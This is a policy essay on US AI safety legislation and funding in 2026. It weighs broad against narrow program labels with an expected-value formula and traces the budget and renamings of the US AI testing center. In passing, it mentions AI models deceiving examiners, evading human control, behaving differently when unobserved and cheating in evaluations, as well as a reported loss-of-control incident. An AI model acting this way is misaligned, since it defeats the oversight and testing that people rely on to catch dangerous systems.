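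Under the negotiators' rough plan, companies would have a "duty of care", and the commerce secretary could ask them to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. OpenAI was itself lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements.

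The talks lasted less than three weeks before they stalled. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported a standstill, with no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that the two parties had no agreement yet.

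Others tried smaller bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. His bill would require an AI "kill switch" that companies would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, while his bills on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency passed. One objection is poor evidence of what the other 99 senators think, but a single appropriator who strongly dislikes a small program's stated purpose could also block it.

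These failures don't show that Congress won't pay to prevent catastrophe. The negotiators were arguing about how much power the government should have over some of the richest companies in the world, and about whether states would lose their own laws. A testing budget requires little of companies and leaves state laws in place, so many of the people who fought over the Senate draft would have no particular reason to fight over funding for NIST.

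The president's reaction is a bigger obstacle. On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", in a post that Solender quotes. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother innovation, and two weeks later the White House had AI executives sign a voluntary commitment that Trump described as "morally binding". A Commerce Department official who asked for money to prevent loss of control would now be contradicting the president in writing. Members of Congress are freer to name the risk, so it may matter a good deal who does. Wording that would end an agency manager's career could be fairly safe in a Senate subcommittee's report language, although the manager would then have to carry it out.

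Republicans who spoke at the September hearing mostly kept to the president's position. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Even Hawley, who had broken with his party, argued in terms of ordinary product liability: "they crash a hospital ER, they shut down a bank". His bill covers loss of control, but on camera he described harms that a voter could picture. That fits what Trippenbach and colleagues would advise, and it suggests that a politician can open with concrete harms and still keep catastrophe in the legal text.

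### After the election

In November the Democrats won both chambers, and several of their senators began to name catastrophe openly. In a letter released on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to make AI safety one of three priorities (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, so that AI doesn't advance "beyond our ability to control them". But he began his account of the problem with young people's careers, families' energy bills and farmers' water, and only then raised a possible catastrophic incident. He also wrote that a new committee on AI could help make Democrats the party that Americans trust. That argument seems unlikely to attract Republicans, whose votes he will need because, by his own estimate, Democrats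 could hold at most 56 seats, four short of the number needed to end debate.

In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI risks that Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as "catastrophic." Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework gives the federal government a role in testing. Her position matters because her committee oversees NIST.

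For appropriations, the most relevant convert may be Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader and is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds NIST. If he doesn't become leader, the new majority puts him in line to chair that subcommittee. In late November he proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, citing recent cyber disruptions (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Advocates now know that he doesn't find the subject embarrassing, but his plan sets requirements for companies and doesn't promise money for the government's own testers.

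Support in the House is more bipartisan but still small. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, began work on 19 November. Its three co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas (a different person from Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, the subcommittee's chairman). Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, points out that seven of the other 26 founding members are Republicans, a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Including the co-chairs, the caucus has 21 Democrats and 8 Republicans, about one House member in fifteen.

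The caucus's founders used all three kinds of framing. The name pairs safety with innovation, so a member can join for either. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), the announcement from Representative George Whitesides's office, warns of "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems" and threats to national security, and cites the July break-ins as the reason to act. The caucus's one-page summary, which Smalley quotes, focuses on criminals and hostile states using AI to attack critical infrastructure. Eight Republicans allowed their names on a text about loss of control two months after their president had called AI takeover a hoax. They may have joined mainly for the innovation or the cybersecurity, but the wording evidently didn't deter them.

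Joining a caucus does not commit a legislator to any vote, however. This one has five stated aims, which are to promote legislation, arrange briefings after incidents, advise congressional offices, raise public awareness and help shape the agenda. None of them mentions appropriations. Senate appropriators released their 2027 bill for NIST the same month, after the break-ins, the resignation and the election, and still kept to the language of competitiveness.

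## What does a broad label cost in diluted aims?

Appropriators who write about competitiveness may still pay for work that helps prevent a catastrophe. Whether safety advocates should accept money on those terms depends on how much of it reaches that work. A simple formula compares the options:

expected useful money = *p* × *B* × *s*

Here *p* is the chance that Congress funds the program, *B* is its yearly budget, and *s* is its catastrophe-relevant share, the fraction of its spending that bears on preventing catastrophic harm. Advocates of a broad label hope it raises *p* and perhaps *B*, but dilution lowers *s*.

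### The break-even share

Suppose advocates can ask for either a narrow program that openly tests for catastrophic risks or a broad one for "trustworthy AI". To use illustrative numbers, the narrow program has a 50% chance of getting $10 million and would spend 90% of it on relevant work, so its expected spending on that work is 0.5 × $10 million × 0.9, or $4.5 million. The broad program has a 90% chance of getting $55 million and would spend a share *s* of it on relevant work, so its expected spending on that work is $49.5 million × *s*. The broad program is the better choice by this measure if *s* is more than 4.5/49.5, or about 9%.

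Most of this advantage comes from the bigger budget. If both programs had $10 million, the broad one would need a share of 50% to break even. So a label that only wins votes is worth much less than one that wins a larger budget. NIST's $55 million for AI research shows that larger budgets exist under broad labels, but the US center's ceiling stayed at $10 million after it dropped "safety" from its name. For the center, 50% may be the more realistic break-even share.

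A program also has to win its funding again every year. Let *q* be the chance that a program funded in one year is funded in the next. Over five years, each program's expected useful money is *p* × *B* × *s* × (1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴).

| Narrow program's yearly survival | Broad program's yearly survival | Narrow program's useful money over five years | Share at which the broad program breaks even |
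|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | $12.5 million | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | $15.1 million | 9% |
| 90% | 60% | $18.4 million | 16% |

In the bottom row, the broad program has many opponents because it has many aims, while the narrow one has a few loyal sponsors. The hurdle is still only 16%, because the broad budget is so much bigger.

The table assumes that *s* stays the same, which favors the broad program. Suppose instead that the broad program's share starts at 20% and halves every year as other supporters claim their part. With the survival rates in the top row, it still comes out ahead over five years, with $17.7 million of useful money against $12.5 million. But more than half of that arrives in the first year, and from the third year on the narrow program would be expected to provide more. Advocates who judged the broad program after one year would therefore overestimate its long-term advantage.

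### What the formula leaves out

A broad program may satisfy the demand for action. Suppose the advocates plan to ask for both programs, and the broad one would have a share of only 5%, which makes it worth about $2.5 million. If legislators who voted for "trustworthy AI" feel they have dealt with AI safety, the narrow program's chances might fall from 50% to 20%. That would cost 0.3 × $10 million × 0.9, or $2.7 million, so the advocates would have been slightly better off without the broad program. But the broad program could also improve the narrow one's chances if it trained people who later made a good case for it.

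The people a program funds also become its supporters. If it pays professors to study classroom chatbots, some of those professors will soon write to Congress on its behalf. Their support makes the program more likely to survive, but they will want the next budget increase to go to classroom chatbots.

Finally, general research can help prevent catastrophe even when nobody intended it to. A method for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data could help a hospital, and might also help an examiner notice a model behaving strangely. Someone estimating *s* has to decide how much of this research to count. Reasonable people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of five or ten, which matters more than any plausible disagreement about *p*.

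### Why one goal loses ground among many

Economists have a fairly precise explanation for why *s* might fall even if nobody tries to divert the money. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants a worker to do several things at once. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

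In the main version of the model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The employer ties pay to an imperfect measure of each task. A bigger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. So the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any task that competes with it for attention, and the employer may do best by paying a flat wage.

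Suppose the manager of an AI testing program has 100 weeks of staff time. A week spent on technical standards produces a document that an appropriations committee can see, and earns her three points of credit. A week spent testing whether models deceive their examiners earns one point, because the committee can't tell a good test from a bad one. If she cares only about credit, she puts all 100 weeks into standards, even if the deception tests are worth ten times as much to the public as the standards. A real manager has professional pride and some legal duties, so the shift would be less extreme.

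Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, extended the argument to federal agencies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen without lazy staff or industry capture. Even officials who want what Congress wants may neglect such a goal, because Congress can't be sure of their intentions and has to judge them by what it can see. His main case is the Forest Service, which has to provide timber, recreation and wildlife protection, and which some observers accuse of favoring timber. Timber is easier to count than rare animals, which often hide.

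Preventing an AI catastrophe is even harder to measure than protecting a rare animal, since success means that nothing happens. But how much this work conflicts with other goals varies. Biber expects agencies to neglect mainly tasks that interfere with each other, rather than tasks that make each other easier. Security tests and tests for loss of control can share staff and computers, so a security program might do much of the catastrophe work anyway. Research on how to contain a model that has copied itself outside its developer's control has no obvious business customer, and would probably be neglected first.

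There is some evidence that having multiple goals hurts agencies' performance. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of a broad set of US federal agencies, found that those with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or organizations. A testing center would face this conflict if it wanted AI companies to share unreleased models and also had to report what is wrong with those models. The finding is about agencies' overall performance, so we can't tell from it which goal suffers.

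One remedy is to give the neglected goal to a separate unit. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that one worker should get the tasks that are easy to measure and another should get the rest, with weaker incentives. For AI, that suggests a catastrophe-testing group whose budget doesn't depend on how many documents it publishes. But *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a formal model of agency design, shows that one agency with competing missions can do better than two when the tasks need coordination. Shared computers and scarce specialists are a good reason to keep AI testing together. Biber also suggests having another agency comment on the first one's decisions or block the bad ones, which seems excessive for a $10 million center.

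The journalist Ezra Klein has a different worry, that the rules attached to public money each have a sensible purpose but together make housing slow and expensive to build. *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (Klein, 2023) describes Tahanan, a building of 145 studio apartments for homeless people in San Francisco. It took three years and cost less than $400,000 per apartment, while similar projects in the city typically took six years or longer and cost $600,000 to $700,000. A $50 million private grant let the builders avoid rules such as a preference for small contractors and an extra design review by the city's arts commission.

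Klein saw the same habit when the Biden administration offered $39 billion in subsidies for computer chip factories and asked companies about child care, supplier diversity and the climate. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told him that these aims served the project. Builders were scarce, so companies would have to recruit women, who would need child care. Klein accepts part of this argument and admits that adding goals is sometimes right. Slow Boring's *Every policy objective, all the time, all at once* notes that the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, defended the "everything bagel" outright. Without the extra goals, a coalition like that would have no reason to support the policy.

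The break-even calculation assumed that a dollar spent on catastrophe-relevant work buys the same amount in either program. If extra requirements halved what that dollar bought in the broad program, the break-even share would double to 18%. Tahanan is a single building that also saved money by using factory-made apartments, so its numbers can't be assumed to hold for AI testing. Extra goals also aren't always permanent. Congress has cut add-ons from a nuclear security program and kept its core.

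### Two programs at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, started two efforts in 2023 that allow a rough comparison of broad and narrow labels. Each was to cost about $20 million.

The narrower one was the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, where *learning-enabled* means that a system has parts built by machine learning. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals, asked for research that would ensure safety "with high levels of confidence". Its target problems included models that report unjustified confidence and models "competently achieving unintended objectives". The latter is close to what many AI safety researchers fear. NSF also welcomed methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. It excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy, a rule aimed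 directly at preventing dilution. It also excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, so a researcher worried about hackers stealing a dangerous model would have had to apply elsewhere.

People worried about catastrophe helped create the program. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $5 million for it under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an announcement on the Alignment Forum, calls that support essential and mentions a year of negotiation.

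NSF later announced 11 awards worth $10.9 million. Only two of the summaries are explicitly about generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. One, for a Harvard project on the technology's safety in the "near and long term," describes an aim of keeping systems from straying from their intended behavior. The other, for a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois that would check the safety of systems that generate sequences, lists preventing bias among the benefits. Most of the other awards involve self-driving cars, robots, power systems, or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

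The value of *s* here depends on which projects count. If only the two generative AI projects do, it is 2 out of 11, or 18%. Someone who thinks that any rigorous method for keeping a learning system within safe limits could matter for more dangerous systems might count all 11. The low figure suggests that a narrow label doesn't guarantee narrow spending. If 18% replaces the 90% in the first example, the narrow program is worth only about $0.9 million, and the broad program would break even at less than 2%.

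The calculation was different for Open Philanthropy because it was spending its own money. If its $5 million drew in $15 million that NSF would otherwise have spent on unrelated research, the partnership funded $20 million × *s* of relevant work. Spending $5 million directly, with 90% of it relevant, would have funded $4.5 million. The partnership therefore funded more relevant work if *s* was above 22.5%. By the strict count, *s* is just below that threshold, and by the generous count it is well above.

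The broader effort is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which the University of Maryland leads with three other universities. NIST and NSF fund it jointly, and NIST (2023) described a shift toward ethics, human rights and communities whose voices have been marginalized. HigherGov's copy of the award record, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists research on social values, technical design, how people perceive AI, and governance. The government had committed $17.2 million to the institute by September 2025, and the institute's term runs to May 2028.

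The small seed grants that TRAILS gives its own researchers show what "trustworthy" covers in practice. According to the University of Maryland's *Eight Projects Explore Use of Cutting-Edge Technology*, the first round, in January 2024, included a chatbot to help people quit smoking and a robotic companion animal for children with autism. Later that year TRAILS funded work on health misinformation and on adapting AI teaching tools for music, art and physical education. In August 2026 it announced five more projects, including a certificate in responsible AI for public health workers and a study of how people regain trust after AI failures.

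The four rounds funded 25 projects for about $3.5 million. None of the projects is mainly about weapons or loss of control. The closest are three from the round that TRAILS (2025) announced in July: tools for auditing language models, contests for the public to find flaws in AI systems, and a study of how older industries govern safety. Those three make up 12% of the projects, a little above the break-even share in the first example. Adding a project on self-driving cars and another on drones, as the generous count of the narrow program would require, raises the share to 20%.

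The narrower program looks more relevant by either standard, but the choice of standard affects the result as much as the choice of program. The comparison counts projects, based on summaries of a few sentences, and the seed grants are only about a sixth of TRAILS's money. The rest could look quite different, since the institute's technical research includes tools for making AI systems more robust and easier to understand.

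TRAILS is not a fair example of dilution, because its researchers never promised to work on catastrophe. It shows how university researchers used a broad label when few of them had that aim. The staff of a testing center could make other choices under the same label. The two programs also provide very little evidence about *p*. NSF awards grants from large research accounts, so neither program had to defend a single budget line, as the US center must.

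### Can other causes take over the coalition?

So far the threat to *s* has come from managers and researchers. Anton Leicht thinks that it can also come from allies. His target in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, which he wrote in September 2025, is a popular movement, but much of the argument applies to any broad coalition:

1. Loss of control and misuse aren't popular enough as issues to build a movement by themselves, so organizers will have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies.
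2. Useful AI safety policies keep changing as the technology changes, while a mass movement needs a stable demand.
3. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so the movement has no agreed measure to tell it when to change course.
4. Neighboring causes have more popular and more stable demands, so they gradually take over.

Politicians can then satisfy the movement with AI regulation that does little for safety. Leicht contrasts AI with road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and check each time whether fewer people die. The lack of such a measure for AI has the same effect as in Biber's account of agencies.

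*The Flood*, a 2026 essay by Leicht, gives the example of prominent safety groups rejecting the Great American AI Act, a draft published by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The draft would have put a version of the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law, and strengthened and funded the US center. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organized the April letter asking for more money for the center, ran advertisements against Trahan. By Leicht's account, these attacked the override and ignored the draft's merits for safety. He attributes this partly to an "almost impossibly broad" alliance formed to defend state AI laws. Most of its members, such as labor unions and child safety groups, would never have traded those laws for narrow rules on advanced AI.

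This suggests capture but doesn't clearly show it. The safety groups had their own reason to refuse, since they expected a better offer later, and state laws may do a lot for safety. Leicht concedes that the draft almost certainly wouldn't have passed anyway, so the direct loss was small. The more worrying effect is that other legislators may have learned not to propose such trades. *s* doesn't capture any of this, because the money and rules involved never reached a vote.

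Coalition-builders reply that a narrow group would have nothing to trade. As Leicht summarizes their case, Democrats will drive technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against labor and child safety groups. If they are right, a coalition focused only on catastrophe has an *s* near one and a *p* near zero. Leicht would prefer many separate organizations that each make the case for safety to a different audience and keep their other disagreements separate. That might avoid capture, but someone would still have to get them all to back the same line in a spending bill.

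A second reply is that a shared goal can hold a coalition together. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab points to the climate movement, whose members disagree about a great deal but share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She isn't sure that groups worried about AI could agree on any such goal. They would also have no equivalent of global temperature to measure progress by, which is roughly Leicht's point about measurement.

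PauseAI US campaigns for a pause in AI development. Felix de Simone, its organizing director, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with all sorts of worries about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. This condition makes it hard for members who joined because they were worried about their jobs to turn the group into a jobs campaign, though it also excludes people who are worried about AI but oppose a pause.

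A funding request could follow the same rule but ask for something much milder, such as $10 million to test whether AI models behave differently when nobody is watching. A software company and a group that fears extinction could both sign it for different reasons. The company would be less likely to want a test of ways to contain an escaped model.

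## What happened to the US AI safety center as its name changed?

Congress has allowed the US center $10 million every year since fiscal 2024, so a request for that amount would match what the center already gets. The center's name has changed twice in that time, but it is hard to tell from this whether labels affect funding, because a lot else changed over the same period.

### Three names and two lists of duties

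The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI. The institute defined "safety" broadly from the start. Its main job was to lead the government's work on AI safety, especially by evaluating the most advanced models, but it was also supposed to develop standards for identifying AI-made content and give regulators technical guidance on problems such as discriminatory algorithms. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute.

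The executive order was more explicit about catastrophe, giving three examples of abilities that would make a model a serious danger: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore an official concern when the institute opened, although the institute's name was broad enough to also cover harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

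President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center's duties still included testing for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and it could still make voluntary agreements with companies. Its duties no longer covered discriminatory algorithms, the labeling of AI content, or loss of control, the only one of the order's three dangers to be dropped. Its new tasks were to compare American AI systems with foreign ones, look for hidden flaws in the foreign ones, and resist foreign regulation.

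For people worried about catastrophe, the result was mixed. Dropping the work on AI content probably gave a small staff more time for dangerous capabilities. But the staff's duties are to focus on "demonstrable" risks, and in June 2025 few officials would have counted loss of control as one. That requirement became less of an obstacle after the break-ins of July 2026, because a manager could now classify tests for that sort of behavior as cybersecurity.

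The center got its third name in September 2026 as part of Trump's government-wide change of vocabulary. NIST also reworded *Super intelligence*, a topic page that dates from 2017 and now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts". The page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework and to a note on "Trustworthy AI", and the picture at the top still has icons for health, energy and cars. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

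The center's list of duties kept its 2025 wording, which doesn't mention the fear of human extinction, even though the center's name now contains the word that people with that fear use for the thing they fear. Anyone who judged the center by its name would think it had shifted its focus to catastrophe in the autumn of 2026. A House bill to put the center into law would give it another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, Roll Call reported in June.

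### The budget line

The table below separates the center's money from NIST's wider AI budget. Its three main sources are FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*; the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing; and *NIST Budget Update*, slides by two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026). The last column leaves out earmarks. Dashes mark amounts that these budget summaries don't break out.

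| Fiscal year | Stage | US center | NIST's AI work, including the center | NIST without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | up to $10 million | – | – |
| 2025 | Enacted | up to $10 million | – | $1,157 million |
| 2026 | Requested | – | – | about $832 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | up to $10 million | at least $55 million | $1,184 million |
| 2027 | Requested | $27 million | $73 million | $854 million |
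| 2027 | House committee | – | – | $1,025 million |
| 2027 | Senate committee | – | – | about $1,100 million, possibly with earmarks |

The center's funding was $10 million for three years, but the amount was decided only twice, because the 2025 stopgap carried the old amount forward. Congress hasn't yet passed a full-year budget under the center's third name.

The administration wanted to cut $325 million from NIST, the center's parent agency. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the administration accused NIST of funding courses that advance a "radical climate agenda". Congress rejected the cut and increased NIST's budget in 2026, but earmarks made up nearly all of the increase, and the budget for NIST's own laboratory programs fell by $13 million.

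The renamed center kept all its money in a year when the White House was hostile to its parent and the laboratories lost a little. That could suggest the new name helped, but appropriators seem willing to fund AI research alongside almost anything. A Senate Appropriations Committee summary of the final 2026 bill lists AI among "cutting-edge fields" that also include carbon dioxide removal. The summary of the 2027 bill, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists it next to advanced manufacturing.

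In April 2026, the administration requested $27 million for the center for 2027, the first sign of a change in its funding. The request combines the existing $10 million with $0.947 million in routine adjustments and $16.053 million for expansion. The NIST officials' slides give the total as $28 million, apparently because they count the adjustments twice. The expansion money would help pay for 34 new positions, at roughly $470,000 each including computers and contracts. At that rate, $10 million supports about 21 people.

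The request justified the increase as necessary for "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The planned spending is more encouraging for safety advocates. About $11 million of the new money would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". It's unclear how much of that $5 million would go to work on catastrophic risks.

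The administration wanted to expand the center while cutting NIST's total budget, including earmarks, by more than half. AI was one of only two areas of work it spared. In the same budget program as AI, quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. The biotechnology cut might hurt the center, which tests whether AI models can help someone make a virus and may need NIST's biologists for that work.

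### The unfinished 2027 budget

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill provides $725 million for NIST's laboratory research outside earmarks, which the committee's Democrats calculate is $119 million less than in 2026. That is slightly less than even the president requested, so under the House bill a bigger center would mean further cuts to other laboratories.

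The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. The bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), is still marked as a draft, with the day in June left blank. It would give NIST $1.1 billion, which is closer to the 2026 level than the House amount is. That fits the Stand Up for Science Foundation's finding that the Senate bills mostly keep civilian research near its current funding.

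Neither the Senate Republicans' summary nor NIST's breakdown of the House bill has a figure for the center. The 2027 amount will probably depend on a sentence in the negotiators' explanatory statement, as the last one did. If they copy the old sentence, the center will be able to receive at most $10 million for a fourth year, whatever the president requested.

They are unlikely to write it soon. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step toward a year-end package that would combine another stopgap with the annual defense policy bill and a farm bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the talks also involve limits on military operations against Iran, a much bigger obstacle than anything to do with NIST. According to Trapnell, the administration has suggested a stopgap through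 31 March, while some Democrats prefer one that ends in February.

A stopgap to the end of March would normally hold the center near its 2026 funding for half the fiscal year and delay the 34 new positions. Congress can write exceptions for particular programs into a stopgap. The White House has sent a list of requests, but the items Trapnell names are defense, missile defense and fighting wildfires. Democrats will control both chambers by the spring, so the people who settle the center's budget may not be the ones who drafted either bill.

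### Directors, publications and the White House

The center's leadership has been much less stable than its budget. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director, according to ABC News. In May, the Senate confirmed Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, to run NIST. The center accounts for about 1% of the agency's budget, so it's unlikely to get much of his time.

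The center has also stopped publishing its research. By August, members of Congress were asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In April, the administration had asked Congress for money to publish such evaluations, so it evidently didn't plan to keep them secret at that point. The center may have continued testing and kept the results inside the government. Its reasons for not publishing could be harmless, since tests of unreleased models involve companies' secrets, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals do the same.

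In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had become more involved, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. Officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters had reported a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do this work.

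The informality makes this more worrying, because Congress may have no document to examine. Trump has also called AI takeover a hoax, so a scientist who found a model evading human control might have to report it to people who work for him. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

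Others argue that the arrangement might bring the center more money, because officials who work close to the president have more prominence. Some evidence suggests the White House would help. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, told the House Science Committee in July that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", since the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry.

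But Kratsios said this before anyone reported the new arrangement, and the $27 million request came even earlier. The White House already supported a bigger center when the center reported to NIST in the usual way. The center lacks an appropriation, and Congress often ignores the White House on spending, as it did for 2026. Democrats, who take over in January, may also be warier of a testing center that reports to Trump's staff, though there's little sign of this so far. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said in June that she would have supported raising the center's authorized funding to $100 million.

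### What survived

The center's name has changed, but its budget is the same in dollars as it was in 2024, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That amount buys less each year as prices rise. The center also now has to test models that can work for days on their own, which takes more staff time than checking the answers of a 2024 chatbot.

Staffing is harder to judge. The center has no permanent director, and the departure of three senior people would hurt a team of perhaps 20. But the administration asked for 34 new positions, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to wind the center down. The number of experienced testers left below the top level matters most, and neither the budget documents nor the news about directors gives it.

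The center kept its duty to test for weapons and cyberattacks but lost its broader concerns about discrimination and AI content. Its stated purpose became narrower and more relevant to catastrophe, although it omits loss of control. The center's actual work could still differ a great deal from these duties. Its assessment of a Chinese model and its post on agents that cheat in evaluations gave outsiders some idea of how it spent its time, but without new publications they can't estimate how much of its work is relevant to catastrophe. Biber's argument that agencies neglect goals Congress can't measure is more worrying here than it was in 2024, because Congress can now see even less of the center's work.

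### Did the label make a difference?

The flat budget can't settle the question. The new name may have prevented a cut, but inertia explains the same figure more simply.

The bigger threat to the AI Safety Institute in 2025 was probably abolition. No founding law protected it, and an administration that revoked Biden's order and attacked his AI policy as censorship could easily have closed it. By renaming the center and giving it a commercial purpose, Lutnick could keep the technical staff and still claim to have broken with his predecessor. This seems to me the best argument for the new name, though it depends on a guess about what Lutnick would otherwise have done.

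The request for $27 million is some evidence that dropping "safety" from the name helped the center, but not strong evidence. The timing supports this a little, because the request came ten months after the name change and three months before the July break-ins, which therefore can't explain it. Its wording about dominance comes from the president's AI Action Plan, and his budget office seems unlikely to have written the same paragraph for an AI Safety Institute. But the administration wanted to spend more on AI in general while it cut most other science, so a testing center with any acceptable name might have benefited. Congress also hasn't provided the money.

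The break-ins did affect how supporters argued. At the July hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill, said the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year, and he cited "the loss of control at OpenAI" as proof that its work was urgent. He had already proposed $100 million in a June amendment that he later withdrew, according to the House Science Committee, so OpenAI's disclosure gave him a better argument for something he already wanted. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money. The center's bland name, which includes "Standards and Innovation," evidently doesn't stop supporters from citing a frightening incident, and they may not need the name to mention catastrophe if they can do so themselves at a hearing.

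Safety advocates also have to decide whether the larger budget would be worth having on the administration's terms. If 60% of the current $10 million goes to catastrophe-relevant work, the center now spends $6 million on it. If half of the $11 million for new evaluations were also relevant, and none of the $5 million for publishing and American values, that spending would nearly double to $11.5 million, though its share of the budget would fall from 60% to about 43%. These shares are invented, but the increase would still be worthwhile under much more pessimistic ones.

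White House interference could cancel the gain. If half of the relevant findings never reached anyone who could act on them, $11.5 million of testing would be about as useful as $5.75 million of testing with open results, which is slightly less than the center does now. An advocate who had to choose between the extra $17 million and a firm promise that the center could publish its results might reasonably choose the promise.

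## When has a broad label made a program a partisan target?

When Howard Lutnick renamed the US center in 2025, he complained about censorship. The complaint would have made little sense if the center had only tested whether AI models could help build weapons, but it also worked on AI-made content and discriminatory algorithms.

A broad label can have the support of companies, civil rights groups and universities and still draw most of its political support from one party. Suppose 62 senators, 45 Democrats and 17 Republicans, would back a program to test dangerous AI models. If its sponsors add work on biased hiring software, they might gain five Democrats and lose eight Republicans. That would leave 59 votes, one short of the 60 needed to end debate.

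The center is at more risk from someone looking through an agency's work for things to cut than from a Senate vote, because senators rarely vote on anything so small. Partisan coding, in which a term or program comes to be seen as belonging to one party, makes that search easier.

### The Cruz report

In October 2024, Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, accused the National Science Foundation (NSF) of spending $2.05 billion on grants that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist" ideas. They had searched the descriptions of NSF grants awarded between January 2021 and April 2024 for about 700 words and phrases, then narrowed the results in steps.

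| Grants left after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| All grants in the period | 32,198 |
| At least one listed word or phrase | 29,099 |
| More than one | 25,981 |
| Passed a stricter check for phrases such as "cultural bias" | 12,295 |
| More than one match after that check | 6,580 |
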